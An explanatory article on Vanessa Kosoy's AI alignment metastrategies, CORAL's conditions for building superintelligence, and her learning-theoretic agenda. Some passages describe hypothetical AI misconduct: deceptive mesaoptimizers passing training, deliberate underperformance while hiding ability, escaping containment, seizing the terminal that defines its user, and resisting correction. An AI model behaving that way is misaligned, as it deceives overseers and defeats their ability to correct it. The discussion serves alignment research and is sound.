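# Vanessa Kosoy's alignment metastrategy: theory-first versus incrementalist paths to aligned AI

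## The question Kosoy asks and the four answers she names

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend or value. Researchers have proposed many technical approaches. They also disagree about whether to develop a theory of how intelligent agents work before building powerful ones, or to build stronger systems step by step and align each one as it is built.

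Vanessa Kosoy is a mathematician who leads research at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and directs AI research at ALTER. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she describes CORAL's aim as a mathematical theory of agents that would let researchers rigorously analyse the threat from unaligned AI and formally prove that an alignment method works under clear assumptions.

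At the end of 2023, Kosoy addressed the question of order in two posts on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The first, from 27 December, is a critical review of the disagreements between Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The second, *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, followed on 31 December.

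### Strategy, metastrategy and the AI defense system

Kosoy distinguishes an alignment strategy from an alignment metastrategy. A strategy is a high-level approach to the technical problem, such as having an AI learn human values or handing alignment research over to AI systems. A metastrategy is a high-level approach to finding a technical solution that works, and finding it in time. Two groups could both want an AI that learns human values but differ in metastrategy, with one spending a decade on theory and the other starting training next month. Kosoy admits in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* that the word "high-level" is somewhat arbitrary, since many layers lie between a general direction and a finished design. Her proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, is much more specific than "learn human values" but still not specific enough to implement.

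The alignment problem has to be solved before anyone builds an unaligned transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change civilization profoundly. On Kosoy's view, a harmless AI is not enough, because even if one laboratory builds a system that does what its owners want and never hurts anyone, another laboratory can still build a dangerous one. Preventing this requires what Kosoy calls an AI defense system, which could either keep people from creating unaligned AI or disable such an AI once it exists. The aligned AI therefore has to be capable enough to serve in the defense, which is a much higher bar than good behaviour.

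She prefers this term to Yudkowsky's "pivotal act", a single drastic step that ends the danger. His notorious example is an AI that melts the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. Kosoy thought the older phrase carried too many assumptions and tended to start political arguments. Christiano doubts that any one act needs to be pivotal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the 2022 article that Kosoy reviewed, he argues that aligned AI systems can lower the risk by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the danger convincingly, and by using up resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. If many modest contributions can add up to a defense, each system has to do less, and the incrementalist path looks better.

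### Prosers and Poets

The classification in the second post grew out of a cruder one in the first, where Kosoy named the two ends of a previously unnamed axis. She called one camp "Prosers", after prosaic alignment, which is alignment research that works with existing machine-learning methods and their scaled-up successors. She called the other camp "Poets". Prosers tend to expect AI to advance smoothly, and they trust in reproducing a problem in the laboratory and iterating on the design. Poets are more pessimistic, expect sudden jumps, and want to solve problems on paper before they appear in a working system. Her example of a Poet was Yudkowsky, and she counted Christiano and most people in industry safety teams as Prosers. Kosoy acknowledged that almost nobody is a purist, and she hoped the names were ridiculous enough to keep the camps from becoming factions. She classed herself as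 a Poet, though a more hopeful one than Yudkowsky, because she expected TAI to take longer and believed in her own research programme.

Kosoy spends much of the review explaining why she is pessimistic about prosaic alignment. One worry is that training will produce an agent with a goal that nobody gave it, which the field calls mesaoptimization. Training favours systems that score well on some objective, and modelling the world and planning help with almost any objective, so training may well favour a planner. But a planner with a different goal can still score well in order to survive training, then pursue its own goal after deployment. Kosoy thinks the danger grows the more developers obtain capability by brute force instead of by designing algorithms they understand.

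Christiano agrees with much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts that, beyond some level of capability, AIs with very different motives would all do well in training. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about the implications, arguing that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance and that training that constantly demands impressive work will select against systems that hide what they can do. Kosoy replied with a case in which that selection would have little effect. Developers might train an AI in a field with plentiful data and then use it in one where data are scarce. The AI could deliberately fail in the second field while hiding its ability to succeed.

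Some Prosers hope to contain such an agent by splitting its work into small pieces, each of which a human overseer checks while seeing very little else. This approach, called "factored cognition", gives the AI few openings to manipulate the overseer. Kosoy thought the AI might still escape containment through the remaining openings or a flaw in the computer system it runs on. She also doubted that people can split the relevant work at all. The idea is modeled on formal proofs, whose lines can be checked separately. But judging a complicated informal argument may require learning what amounts to a new language, which nobody can do from one small fragment. Kosoy accepted Christiano's more general point that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but still saw major challenges in making checking-based alignment methods foolproof.

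Another difficulty with imitation is that a model that learns to predict human text has no information about which features of the text matter. If a user wants a correct fact, it is irrelevant whether the spelling is British or American, but the standard training measure penalises a wrong guess about the spelling just as it penalises one about the fact. Imitating people well enough to do a task is therefore harder than doing the task, and Kosoy concluded that an agent designed for the task would need far fewer resources. Developers can overcome this disadvantage by adding reinforcement learning, which rewards results, and she noted that this was already standard practice for language models. But the system then no longer simulates a human, so it loses whatever safety came from imitation. Christiano put the chance that imitation of human thought would be economically competitive when TAI arrives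 at about 50%, so their views on this point were fairly close.

The last topic was generalization, the way a trained network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Nobody can fully explain it. Alignment researchers often reason as if networks worked like a bounded form of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favours simple explanations. Kosoy pointed out that even the simple bounded versions require too much computation to be what networks really do. They also don't explain adversarial examples (tiny changes to an input that fool a network) or "grokking", in which a network that has only memorised its training data suddenly begins to generalize. Christiano agreed that these questions are subtle and mostly open, and expected researchers to learn a lot about them in advance. Kosoy expected them to learn something, but feared they would not learn enough in time without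 a halt.

The doubts about splitting tasks and about imitation concern particular techniques, and a Proser can drop a technique that fails and look for another. The points about unintended goals and generalization apply more broadly, but they are largely arguments from ignorance. Kosoy defends such arguments with a point she credits to Yudkowsky. An overlooked factor in a rocket's design is much more likely to blow the rocket up than to make it more efficient, so when the target is narrow, ignorance counts against success. Even so, objections to today's techniques don't refute the larger procedure, which is meant to keep finding new ones. Four days later, Kosoy called her earlier treatment of the metastrategy "too sloppy" and set out to fix it.

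By then Yudkowsky had also rejected the label "Poet", replying under the review that he did not think anyone could solve the problem on paper. He thought that experiments on systems weak enough to be safe would not carry over to dangerous ones, and that theory would not make up for this. His message to humanity was "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop and make themselves more intelligent before going on. Kosoy asked how the augmented people would then solve alignment, if not by theory or cautious experiment. He answered that they could solve it however they liked, once they no longer expected things to work that sometimes don't. Some readers found this coy, but his position is missing from the axis from Proser to Poet, because he shares the Poets' distrust of experiment and has no more faith in theory.

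### Four metastrategies

*AI Alignment Metastrategy* describes four metastrategies instead of two camps. Under the conservative metastrategy, Kosoy's favourite, people halt other work on AI capability as far as they can, develop a mathematical theory of agents, and test it cautiously before deploying a defense system. Under the incrementalist metastrategy, which she attributes to adherents of prosaic alignment and to the more safety-conscious people at leading AI labs, developers advance capability, align and check the new system, and repeat. She covers the other two, the Butlerian and the transhumanist, more briefly.

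### The Butlerian metastrategy

The Butlerian metastrategy is to postpone TAI indefinitely. The name recalls the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's Dune novels. Kosoy knew of few advocates and used the label mainly to mark one end of a scale. She wrote that most metastrategies fall somewhere on that scale, depending on how completely and for how long their supporters expect to stop irresponsible AI research.

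Kosoy saw two major problems. The first is that humanity would have to build its AI defense system without the help of TAI, and the system would have to be preventive, since people without TAI could hardly hope to disable a hostile TAI. She judged this extremely difficult, probably much harder than solving alignment. The second is that success would mean a future without TAI, and so without the enormous value she thinks an aligned TAI could bring.

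Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* gives some support to the first point. It describes "don't build powerful AI systems" as a hard policy problem, requiring a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. But Christiano also thought ordinary policy influence, such as restricting access to powerful computers, was more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky's overall pessimism would imply. Kosoy's comparison also depends on her own estimate of how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless could accept everything she writes about the difficulty of a permanent ban and still prefer the ban. The loss of value counts only against a permanent ban, since a pause of some decades would delay the benefits without giving them up. The conservative metastrategy also begins with a pause, so it faces part of the same political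 difficulty for as long as the theory takes to develop.

### The transhumanist metastrategy

This is Yudkowsky's "back off and augment" set out in steps. People would stop all work on AI as far as possible, or at least any work with implications for capability. They would then develop technology to substantially raise human intelligence and leave alignment to the people they had augmented, presuming they would find far better solutions than anyone now alive. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability and should pursue cognitive enhancement first, for example by uploading human minds to computers.

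Kosoy gives three reasons for pessimism about augmenting human intelligence. First, substantially augmenting adults seems to her harder than aligning AI; she has a plan for alignment but is not sure anyone has a serious plan for augmentation. Genetic methods, which she calls epilogenics, look more tractable but would take too long. Second, augmentation may be unsafe because the brain is undocumented "spaghetti code", and a change that greatly raises intelligence could also shift a person's values in ways that are critical and hard to detect, not least because the augmented person would have an incentive to hide the shift. Third, she believes most countries outlaw the human experiments the plan requires, and changing those laws in time would be a major challenge.

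The first of these is the weakest evidence, since it compares two unsolved problems, one of which Kosoy works on. She says the theory in her own plan has a long way to go. Her verdict on the transhumanist route is also milder than it looks from the list. If the augmented humans turned out safe, the work would have done nothing to speed up AI, which she cannot say of incrementalism, and she thought it might make sense to pursue augmentation alongside the conservative path.

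When weighing safety, Kosoy counted ordinary humans as "an aligned starting point". RogerDearnaley, an AI engineer who comments on LessWrong, disagreed. He wrote that humans are not aligned with one another, giving Stalin and the people of Russia as an example. In his view, people of roughly equal ability make good allies as long as they get decent pay and the police are competent, but an aligned AI would have to be wholly selfless and want only what its users want. He thought only such an agent would stay safe once it was much smarter than its users. Augmented humans would keep their evolved drives, and because they would have full human rights, nobody could confine them as one might confine an AI. He expected friendship and kinship to keep relations stable for a decade or two, but thought that after a generation or so the superior species would out-compete the inferior one.

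Another commenter asked whether this applied to a gain of one standard deviation in IQ, roughly what embryo selection might offer. The reply was no, because the danger would begin at about twice the intelligence of the average police detective, when a person could reliably get away with crimes, and fifteen IQ points is far less than that. Nobody has crime records for a decent sample of people with IQs of 200 to 250, so the estimate extrapolates from other large gaps in power, such as when someone gains executive office. The participants eventually agreed that slow or limited augmentation should carry little danger, provided it does not itself shift people's values, and that the enhancement projects then under way deserved support.

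That agreement supports the projects more than the metastrategy. Yudkowsky argues that alignment is too hard for people at their present level, so his case requires large gains from augmentation, and Dearnaley's argument starts to apply when gains are large. It is an open question whether any amount of augmentation is both enough to solve alignment and small enough to be safe, and neither side had evidence on it.

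In a related dispute under Kosoy's first post, one commenter called Yudkowsky's proposal a worse version of OpenAI's plan to leave alignment to future AI researchers, because society would accept controls on an AI that it would never accept on a person. Another replied that Yudkowsky's proposal assumes humans have good values and has to supply the intelligence, which is a problem in biology, while OpenAI's plan assumes the AI is intelligent and has to supply the values, which is the alignment problem itself. This is a good answer if the assumption about humans holds, but Dearnaley's comment disputes that assumption.

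### Whether four headings are enough

A commenter on *AI Alignment Metastrategy* doubted that the classification helps at all. The easiest of the commenter's complaints to confirm is that Kosoy is gentler with the conservative option, which she favours. She names three problems with incrementalism, two with the Butlerian option and three with the transhumanist one. She names only one main way the conservative option could fail, which is that other people's reckless research produces unaligned TAI first. She responds briefly in a footnote to critics who doubt that her kind of theory is possible, and refers readers to other writings for the positive case.

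The commenter also said that Kosoy leaves out organisation, governance and politics, each of which could combine with a technical plan in different ways. This is partly fair. Kosoy does bring in politics from the first line of the conservative procedure, which is to stop other capability work "as much as possible", and she adds that the procedure calls for regulation against irresponsible actors. But she does not say what the rules would contain or how anyone would get governments to adopt them.

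The commenter's remaining objection was that many existing proposals don't fit under any of the four headings without losing important nuance. A reasonable test is the Open Agency Architecture, one of about ten proposals the commenter listed, by David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad. According to a short summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, a proposal on the same list that builds on Davidad's, the plan is to use near-AGIs (AI systems just short of general human-level ability) to build a detailed simulation of the world, then train an AI inside the simulation and formally verify there that it respects people's coarse preferences and avoids catastrophe.

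The plan fits partly under both the conservative and the incrementalist headings. The formal verification looks conservative, since people would demand a mathematical guarantee before they relied on the system. But the plan also needs someone to build near-AGIs, and under the conservative procedure, everyone outside it is supposed to stop that kind of work until the theory is finished. Incrementalism would produce the near-AGIs, but the summary describes one large step from near-AGI to a verified system, not a cycle of advancing, aligning and checking.

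Much of the awkwardness goes away if Davidad's plan is a strategy in Kosoy's sense, a design for the technical solution, and the metastrategy is whatever leads people to carry it out. A world that had halted capability research could reach the plan late, through theory, while a company racing ahead could reach it early. The same applies to OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research, also on the commenter's list, since Kosoy herself gives delegating alignment research to AI as an example of a strategy. Part of the objection remains, because a real plan may rely on laboratories for capability and on mathematics for assurance, and none of the four headings covers that mixture. Kosoy's scale, from no halt to a permanent one, could include it, but only after the plan's proponents had decided how much AI research they want stopped and for how long.

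## The conservative metastrategy: theory first, then cautious tests

The conservative metastrategy requires a halt long enough to develop and test a theory. Kosoy writes it as a five-step algorithm in which one step loops back to an earlier one.

### The five steps

The first step is to stop all work on AI capability outside the process, as far as possible. This takes political support, but the rest of the procedure can begin under a partial halt. In a 2024 interview with Will Petillo for the series Guardians of Alignment, Kosoy said that even a successful policy of delay only gains time, and that people then have to ask what the time is for. She answered that it is for developing theory.

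In the second step, researchers use the time to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents until they can propose adequate alignment protocols with high confidence. An alignment protocol is a worked-out method for building an AI that pursues what its users want. Kosoy doesn't say how high the confidence should be or who should judge it.

Kosoy also wants researchers to order their work so that theoretical results that would help anyone who wants a more powerful AI come as late as possible. Suppose one result defines what it means for an AI to have a particular person as its user, while another describes a way to learn from far less data. The learning method would be much more useful to a company racing for capability, so it should wait unless the definition depends on it. Kosoy showed the same caution in the interview, where she declined to speculate about what would make AI more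 powerful because she didn't think it was good for that information to be public.

The condition is hard to keep. In a funding request for CORAL, Kosoy lists compositional learning theory, the study of how a learner can take advantage of the world being made of parts, among the group's main topics. She expects it to explain how algorithms can exponentially reduce the data and computation they need, and thinks it may lead to new algorithms that compete with deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Such results could be used directly to make AI more capable, and CORAL is already working toward them. This is consistent with "as late as possible" if the alignment results can't be reached without them, but Kosoy does not argue this in the request.

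In the third step, researchers design and run tests of the theory that carry minimal risk even if the theory contains errors or its assumptions fail in practice. A correct proof about an agent in one kind of environment, for example, doesn't guarantee safety if the real environment is of another kind. The safety of a test therefore can't depend on the theory being right, because the test would then do damage in exactly the case it was meant to detect. It has to come from something else, such as using a system too weak to do much harm whatever its goals turn out to be.

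If the tests reveal a problem, the fourth step is to return to the theory and find out what was wrong with it before building the next system. Kosoy told Petillo that AI companies instead tweak a system until the problem goes away, which she called a "bandaid method" that works until it fails. The fifth step is to continue this way with gradually more ambitious tests until people are ready to deploy an AI defense system.

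Experiments are therefore a large part of the procedure, but they come after theory. In the interview, Kosoy said researchers should do both, with experimenters finding new phenomena for theorists to explain and theorists telling experimenters which questions are worth asking. She wanted extra effort to go into theory because it had fallen behind. She also planned to set up an experimental group to work closely with her, but had not yet done so.

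The drawback of requiring harmless tests is that the systems safest to test are the least like the ones people worry about. Yudkowsky similarly doubted that experiments on weak systems would carry over to dangerous ones. Wyeth (2026) gives a reason for this doubt in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*. People normally deal with a learning system's flaws by deploying it, seeing what goes wrong and patching it. This works while people are the most capable agents around, but a sufficiently competent AI can interfere with the correction. A weak system can't, so good results from testing one don't establish how a strong one would behave. The theory would have to justify extrapolating from weak systems to strong ones, and the tests could not fully check whether it did.

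### What a competent civilization would do

Kosoy argues in the post that it is "pretty clear" that a competent civilization would follow the conservative metastrategy, since it seems to be the only path to a good long-term outcome without unnecessary risks. To critics who doubt that her kind of theory is possible, she replies that such a civilization would at least make a serious attempt at the theory before trying anything else.

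She makes a big concession, which is that the argument is only suggestive and doesn't prove the conservative metastrategy is best for people concerned about AI risk in our actual civilization. A competent civilization could carry out the halt, so its theorists would have all the time they needed. If the halt fails, the theorists may have only half a theory when somebody else's TAI arrives, and they might have done more good by working on the systems companies were building. Her answer to the critics has a similar gap, since it gives a good reason to attempt the theory but no indication of how long to keep trying before turning to something else.

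One commenter on the post also questioned the premise, arguing that a civilization would be this cautious only if it was roughly utilitarian and "long-termist" (giving great weight to the far future), which humans tend not to be. The objection is partly right about the length of the delay. If aligned TAI could cure diseases, a civilization that cared mainly about people now alive would see the deaths from those diseases during the pause as a heavy loss. But unaligned TAI could also kill people now alive, so even a civilization with no interest in the far future has a reason to avoid unnecessary risks. How long it would wait depends on how large it thinks the risk is and how much it expects further theory to reduce it.

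### Taking longer and relying on mathematics

The same commenter's stronger objection was that Kosoy combines two separable ideas, taking longer and relying on mathematics as the main route to alignment. People could halt capability work for thirty years and spend the time on careful experiments and psychology. They could also develop the mathematics without any halt, as Kosoy is doing now.

The commenter thought the common belief that mathematics is safer was baseless, and suspected some "physics envy" among alignment researchers. The commenter doubted that anyone would get from atoms to human values by mathematics in a form engineers could implement, and thought a precise definition of agency might not help engineers make a real system do what people like. The commenter expected machine learning, AI design, computer science and psychology to be more useful, however long the work takes.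 These fields use mathematics, but they don't rely heavily on problems stated precisely enough to have provable answers.

Another participant called this a chicken-and-egg question, because the habits of these fields could be evidence either that people can make a friendly AI with that level of rigour or that the fields are not yet mature enough to make one. The commenter agreed that practice in other fields is no guide to the right approach, but replied that there is no evidence for a mathematical approach either, only "loose intuitions and preferences".

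The commenter added that Yudkowsky, who originated the arguments for mathematics, now supposedly thought the best plan was to stop, start over and do better mathematics, and that even this plan was more than 99% likely to fail. The commenter said the arguments against less rigorous approaches are also weak, so those approaches probably offer better odds.

The commenter is right that the two things are separable. This weakens the argument from a competent civilization, which supports patience much better than it supports mathematics. The chicken-and-egg reply is also sound, because nobody has yet aligned a superhuman AI by any method, so the record of other fields can't settle how much rigour the job needs. But the claim about better odds doesn't follow. It relies on Yudkowsky's pessimism about one plan and omits his pessimism about the alternatives. It also fits badly with his "back off and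 augment" proposal, which doesn't depend on solutions on paper. If the arguments on both sides are weak, it is more reasonable to conclude, as the commenter also did, that nobody yet knows how hard it is to align an AI built from deep networks.

Kosoy wants to combine a pause with mathematical work because she thinks, as she told Petillo, that people cannot reliably extrapolate from experiments without an underlying theory. If she is right, a long pause spent only on experiments would teach people a lot about weak systems but little about how stronger ones will behave. If she is wrong, and people can predict the behaviour of stronger systems from good experiments, then most of the benefit of her procedure comes from the pause.

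### Whether there is time

Kosoy admits that the conservative metastrategy could fail because someone else builds unaligned TAI first. Whether that happens depends on how fast the theory advances and how fast others progress toward TAI.

Few people are working on her version of the theory. In the funding request, Kosoy lists CORAL's team as herself and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor. The group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year and wanted money to hire a third researcher for roughly a year, but the request raised nothing.

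Kosoy's forecast in 2024 left time for slow work. She told Petillo that AI capable of posing existential risks was realistically still "multiple decades" away, and that expecting AGI within ten years was "a little extreme". She contrasted her view with MIRI's, which had moved from theory towards public outreach and policy because its leaders thought too little time remained to develop a theory. She said she was less pessimistic than other people at MIRI only because she expected to have more time.

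The forecast looks much too long in late 2026. In the interview, Kosoy said that language models were not doing anything strongly superhuman, apart from the breadth of their knowledge. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Forbes Australia reported that Christiano, speaking at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. This is one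 expert's judgement and could be wrong, but in 2022 he argued that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic, and three years is a small fraction of the time Kosoy was counting on.

AI that proves hard theorems may also speed up the theory, though somebody still has to work out which statements about agents are worth proving. Kosoy's reason for staying with theory did not rest entirely on her forecast either, since she told Petillo that a foundational theory is the key in practically any world. That can still be true if the deadline is short, but the halt then becomes much more important, because the theory is of little use if it is finished after the AI it was meant to make safe.

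Some newer groups are trying to use theory without waiting for a halt. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". Sequent, since renamed Resolution, looks for principled reasons to expect that an AI which behaves well under controlled conditions will also behave well outside them. Those reasons could be mathematical guarantees or could come from a better scientific understanding of deep learning.

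Another group studies idealized agents mathematically and plans to try the most promising methods on agents built from today's language models. According to *Announcing AIXI Labs*, its founders are highly uncertain when superintelligence will arrive. They hope that rigorous work will strengthen the scientific consensus about the danger and, if alignment is demonstrably very hard, eventually produce a solid case for a pause. This reverses Kosoy's order, in which the halt comes first and gives people time to develop the theory. She told Petillo of a related hope, that theory might supply stronger arguments that AI is dangerous or show that everyone can relax. But a theory has to be fairly well developed before anyone can use it to persuade governments, so it can't do much to bring about the early part of the halt.

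### CORAL's conditions for building superintelligence

On 15 May 2026, Wyeth's *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* raised the question of what CORAL would do without a halt. It discussed computational superimitation (COSI), CORAL's approach to designing an aligned AI. Wyeth thought that very few people understood COSI's assumptions well enough to question them, and hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that they had specified alignment properly and then try to build a superintelligence.

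The worry came from a general doubt about specifying alignment in mathematics. Suppose a designer defines the AI's user as whoever has access to a certain terminal. The AI could then seize the terminal and become its own user. Wyeth accepted that a clean definition may exist, but thought it would be very hard to be sure of having found it, because unforeseen philosophical confusions could invalidate the reasoning.

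Kosoy replied under the post on behalf of herself and CORAL, adding that Appel might have a different view. She hopes that CORAL will build a superintelligence based on COSI or a successor to it, but only under four conditions:

1. The theory is much more developed than it is now.
2. Researchers have validated the assumptions extensively in theory. They would reduce them as far as possible to a simple and intuitive core, work out their implications in detail, and connect them to other fields, such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
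3. Researchers have validated the assumptions extensively in practice, by building scaled-down models and examining them with interpretability tools (methods for finding out what happens inside an AI) that also come out of the theory.
4. Waiting for still stronger validation is infeasible, because unaligned superintelligence is about to emerge from other projects and those projects refuse to coordinate on a pause.

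She said CORAL wants thoughtful criticism from other researchers and will vocally support a global moratorium on AI that would apply to CORAL too. Without a moratorium, though, the group doesn't commit to waiting for a global academic consensus, which she thinks will never come.

Most of this is the 2023 procedure in more detail. The requirements for the theory clarify what "high confidence" might involve, and the scaled-down models are the kind of cautious tests she had already called for. The new conditions are stricter in two ways. The original halt covered only work outside the process, but the moratorium would also apply to CORAL. The 2023 procedure also let people go ahead once their tests had gone well, whereas CORAL would now hold back even a well-tested design for as long as it could safely keep testing.

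In the 2023 procedure, people test until they are ready and return to the theory if they find a problem, however long that takes, but under the 2026 conditions a rival's progress can cut the testing short. Kosoy gives no threshold for "extensively validated", so CORAL would have to decide whether its evidence was good enough while believing that somebody else was about to release an unaligned superintelligence. The group would then be tempted to accept results that would otherwise have sent it back to the theory. Outside critics could check its judgment, but only if enough of them had learned to follow the mathematics.

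The conditions are best understood as the conservative metastrategy applied under pressure, with a real loss of caution at the last step. They also leave CORAL without a plan if other projects are close to superintelligence and the theory is not ready, which is the situation that the forecasts of late 2026 make most urgent. Taken literally, the conditions would then forbid CORAL from building, and it could only keep campaigning for the moratorium.

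## What the mathematical theory is meant to supply

CORAL's conditions for building a superintelligence all depend on a theory that is still mostly unwritten. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes what that theory should contain. The agenda (LTA) aims at a general theory of agents and builds on learning theory, the mathematics of how much data and computation a learner needs. Kosoy defines an agent as a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to plan towards its goals. People count as agents too, so the same theory could describe both an AI and the person whose values it should learn.

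### Why Kosoy wants a theory

One reason to want a mathematical theory is that it makes proofs possible. Given a mathematical model of an AI and its surroundings, researchers could prove that a design is aligned, or at least state a precise conjecture and gather strong evidence for it, as cryptographers do. A proof would not make the AI safe by itself, and Kosoy compares this to how a provably secure protocol can fail when a user picks a birthday as the password. But people would have to trust a list of stated assumptions instead of a long chain of informal steps, any of which might hide a mistake. They could use physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology to check those assumptions.

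A theory would also help people extrapolate from experiments to larger systems and new designs. Kosoy told Petillo that a measured trend can hold until a phase transition, when the system starts to behave completely differently. The trend alone gives no reason to expect this change. Finally, she argues that a theory supplies better concepts, even when nobody uses it to calculate anything. Engineers who understand heat, work and entropy find it easier to reason about an engine, even informally.

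Petillo asked why AI should differ from climate change, where people can point to present measurements as evidence of future harm. Kosoy replied that climate scientists have physics, which explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet and gives a fairly solid prediction, though with wide error margins. Without that theory, they would have only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, and people could argue forever about its cause. She thinks the debate about AI is in that position. The comparison is fair, but climate scientists could borrow physics that others had already tested, while the learning theory available to Kosoy does not yet explain why deep networks work.

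Kosoy sees three ways for the theory to reach real systems. Researchers may develop a theory of deep learning, combine it with the theory of agents, and use the result to analyse current kinds of AI. They may instead invent new algorithms that they understand from the start. Failing both, they could reason by analogy, designing a practical system to resemble a simple one that they can prove things about. Deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of actions, was developed this way from a simpler algorithm with a mathematical theory.

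The analogy is the easiest of these to carry out but offers the least assurance, since the practical system may lack the property that made the simple one safe. A theory of deep learning would be the most useful for today's AI, but Kosoy does not prioritize it, because many academics already work on it and she thinks a breakthrough could make AI much more capable.

### AIXI and what it lacks

LTA starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight, a formal version of Occam's razor. It revises the weights as observations arrive and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is ideal only in the sense of being powerful, and Kosoy told Petillo that it would be very unsafe because somebody would still have to give it the right goals.

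In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy organizes the foundational research around five gaps. The most obvious is that no computer can run AIXI. Some of the programs it considers never stop, and no general method can tell which ones. Limiting the programs' running time makes the agent computable but usually still far too slow to use. Efficient methods exist for worlds with few states, but just ten objects with ten possible states each have ten billion joint states. Kosoy is therefore looking for a set of hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world and structured enough for an efficient algorithm to learn.

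AIXI also isn't guaranteed to do well in the world it is actually in, only to do as well as possible on average over all the worlds it considers. One obstacle to a stronger guarantee is that some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose that in one world action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, while in another world the effects are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must risk permanent loss to find out, so no agent can be guaranteed to do well in both.

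Another gap is that AIXI's reward depends only on what it observes, while people care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria. An agent with AIXI's kind of goal might get as much reward from a false report that malaria had ended as from a true one.

AIXI also privileges its own viewpoint, because it gives more weight to hypotheses that describe its observations briefly. Physicists instead prefer short descriptions of particles and fields. A law that is simple in those terms becomes extremely complicated when rewritten as a rule for the colours falling on one person's retina.

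Finally, AIXI models an ideal agent but gives no way to recognize a real one. This matters for an AI that has to learn from people, who are not ideal. Recognizing agents is hard because one can explain any behaviour by inventing a goal of behaving in exactly that way, so even a rock could pass for a perfect agent. Kosoy's proposed measure counts a system as an agent only to the extent that fairly simple goals and beliefs explain its behaviour.

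### A password of 20 digits

The gap in guarantees is the easiest to show with numbers. Learning theorists measure an agent by its regret, the reward it misses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. A regret bound is a proven limit on regret over some number of steps, T. If the limit grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero, and one can reasonably say the agent learns.

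Kosoy's example is a game in which the agent has to guess a password. The password might be 20 binary digits, which the agent enters one per step. If all 20 are right, the agent reaches a state where it receives one unit of reward per step for as long as it stays there. If any digit is wrong, it returns to the start without a hint about which one.

This is a simple world. A program that describes it needs only the rules, which are the same for every password, and the 20 digits. An agent that knows the password can collect its first reward after 20 steps. The longest trip between any two states, called the diameter, takes 39 steps, because an agent that mistypes the first digit has to enter 19 more before it can start again. (Kosoy uses the length of the password as the diameter, but a factor of two makes no difference to the argument.)

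Yet the game is very hard to learn. There are 1,048,576 possible passwords. If they are all equally likely, the agent can do no better than try them one by one, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average, or about 10.5 million steps.

One might have hoped for a regret bound of the form

C × K^a × D^b × T^c,

where K is the length of the shortest description of the world in bits, D is the diameter, and C, a, b and c are fixed numbers, with c less than 1. Such a bound would mean that agents learn simple worlds quickly. The game with 20 digits cannot refute it alone, because C might be enormous. The contradiction appears when the password gets longer.

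Suppose a and b are 3, c is one half, and each game lasts as long as the average search. The agent then misses about three quarters of the available reward, whatever the length of the password. With 40 digits instead of 20, the search takes about 22 trillion steps, so the regret is about two million times larger. K and D roughly double, which multiplies their part of the bound by at most about 66, and the square root of T grows by a factor of about 1,450, so the whole bound is less than 100,000 times larger. If the password keeps growing, the regret must eventually exceed the bound. Other choices of C, a, b and c only delay this, because the search time grows exponentially with the number of digits, while K and D grow linearly.

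The proposed bound is at fault, since no agent could have done better. Kosoy suggests separating the structure of a world from information that is simply random, like the password. A bound could then guarantee that the agent learns the structure quickly without guaranteeing that it guesses the password. Making that distinction precise is one of the agenda's open problems.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Most regret bounds assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. An agent in the real world can't count on this, because the world is far more complicated than anything the agent can compute. The world may also contain other agents, and if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ever finishes.

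Kosoy and her collaborators devised the theory of infra-Bayesianism for this situation, as she explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a definite probability to every outcome, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some probabilities open by allowing a set of probability distributions. The agent then chooses the action whose worst case across the set is best.

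Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by either of two corridors. The empty corridor gets it there on time 70% of the time. In the crowded one, the chance is anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on what people do, which the robot can't predict. It takes the empty corridor because 70% is better than the worst case of 50%. Regret also has to be measured against the best worst case, 70%, even if people happen to be helpful that day and the crowded corridor would have done better. If the robot could learn something more specific, such as that the crowd never brings the chance below 85%, the standard would rise to 85%.

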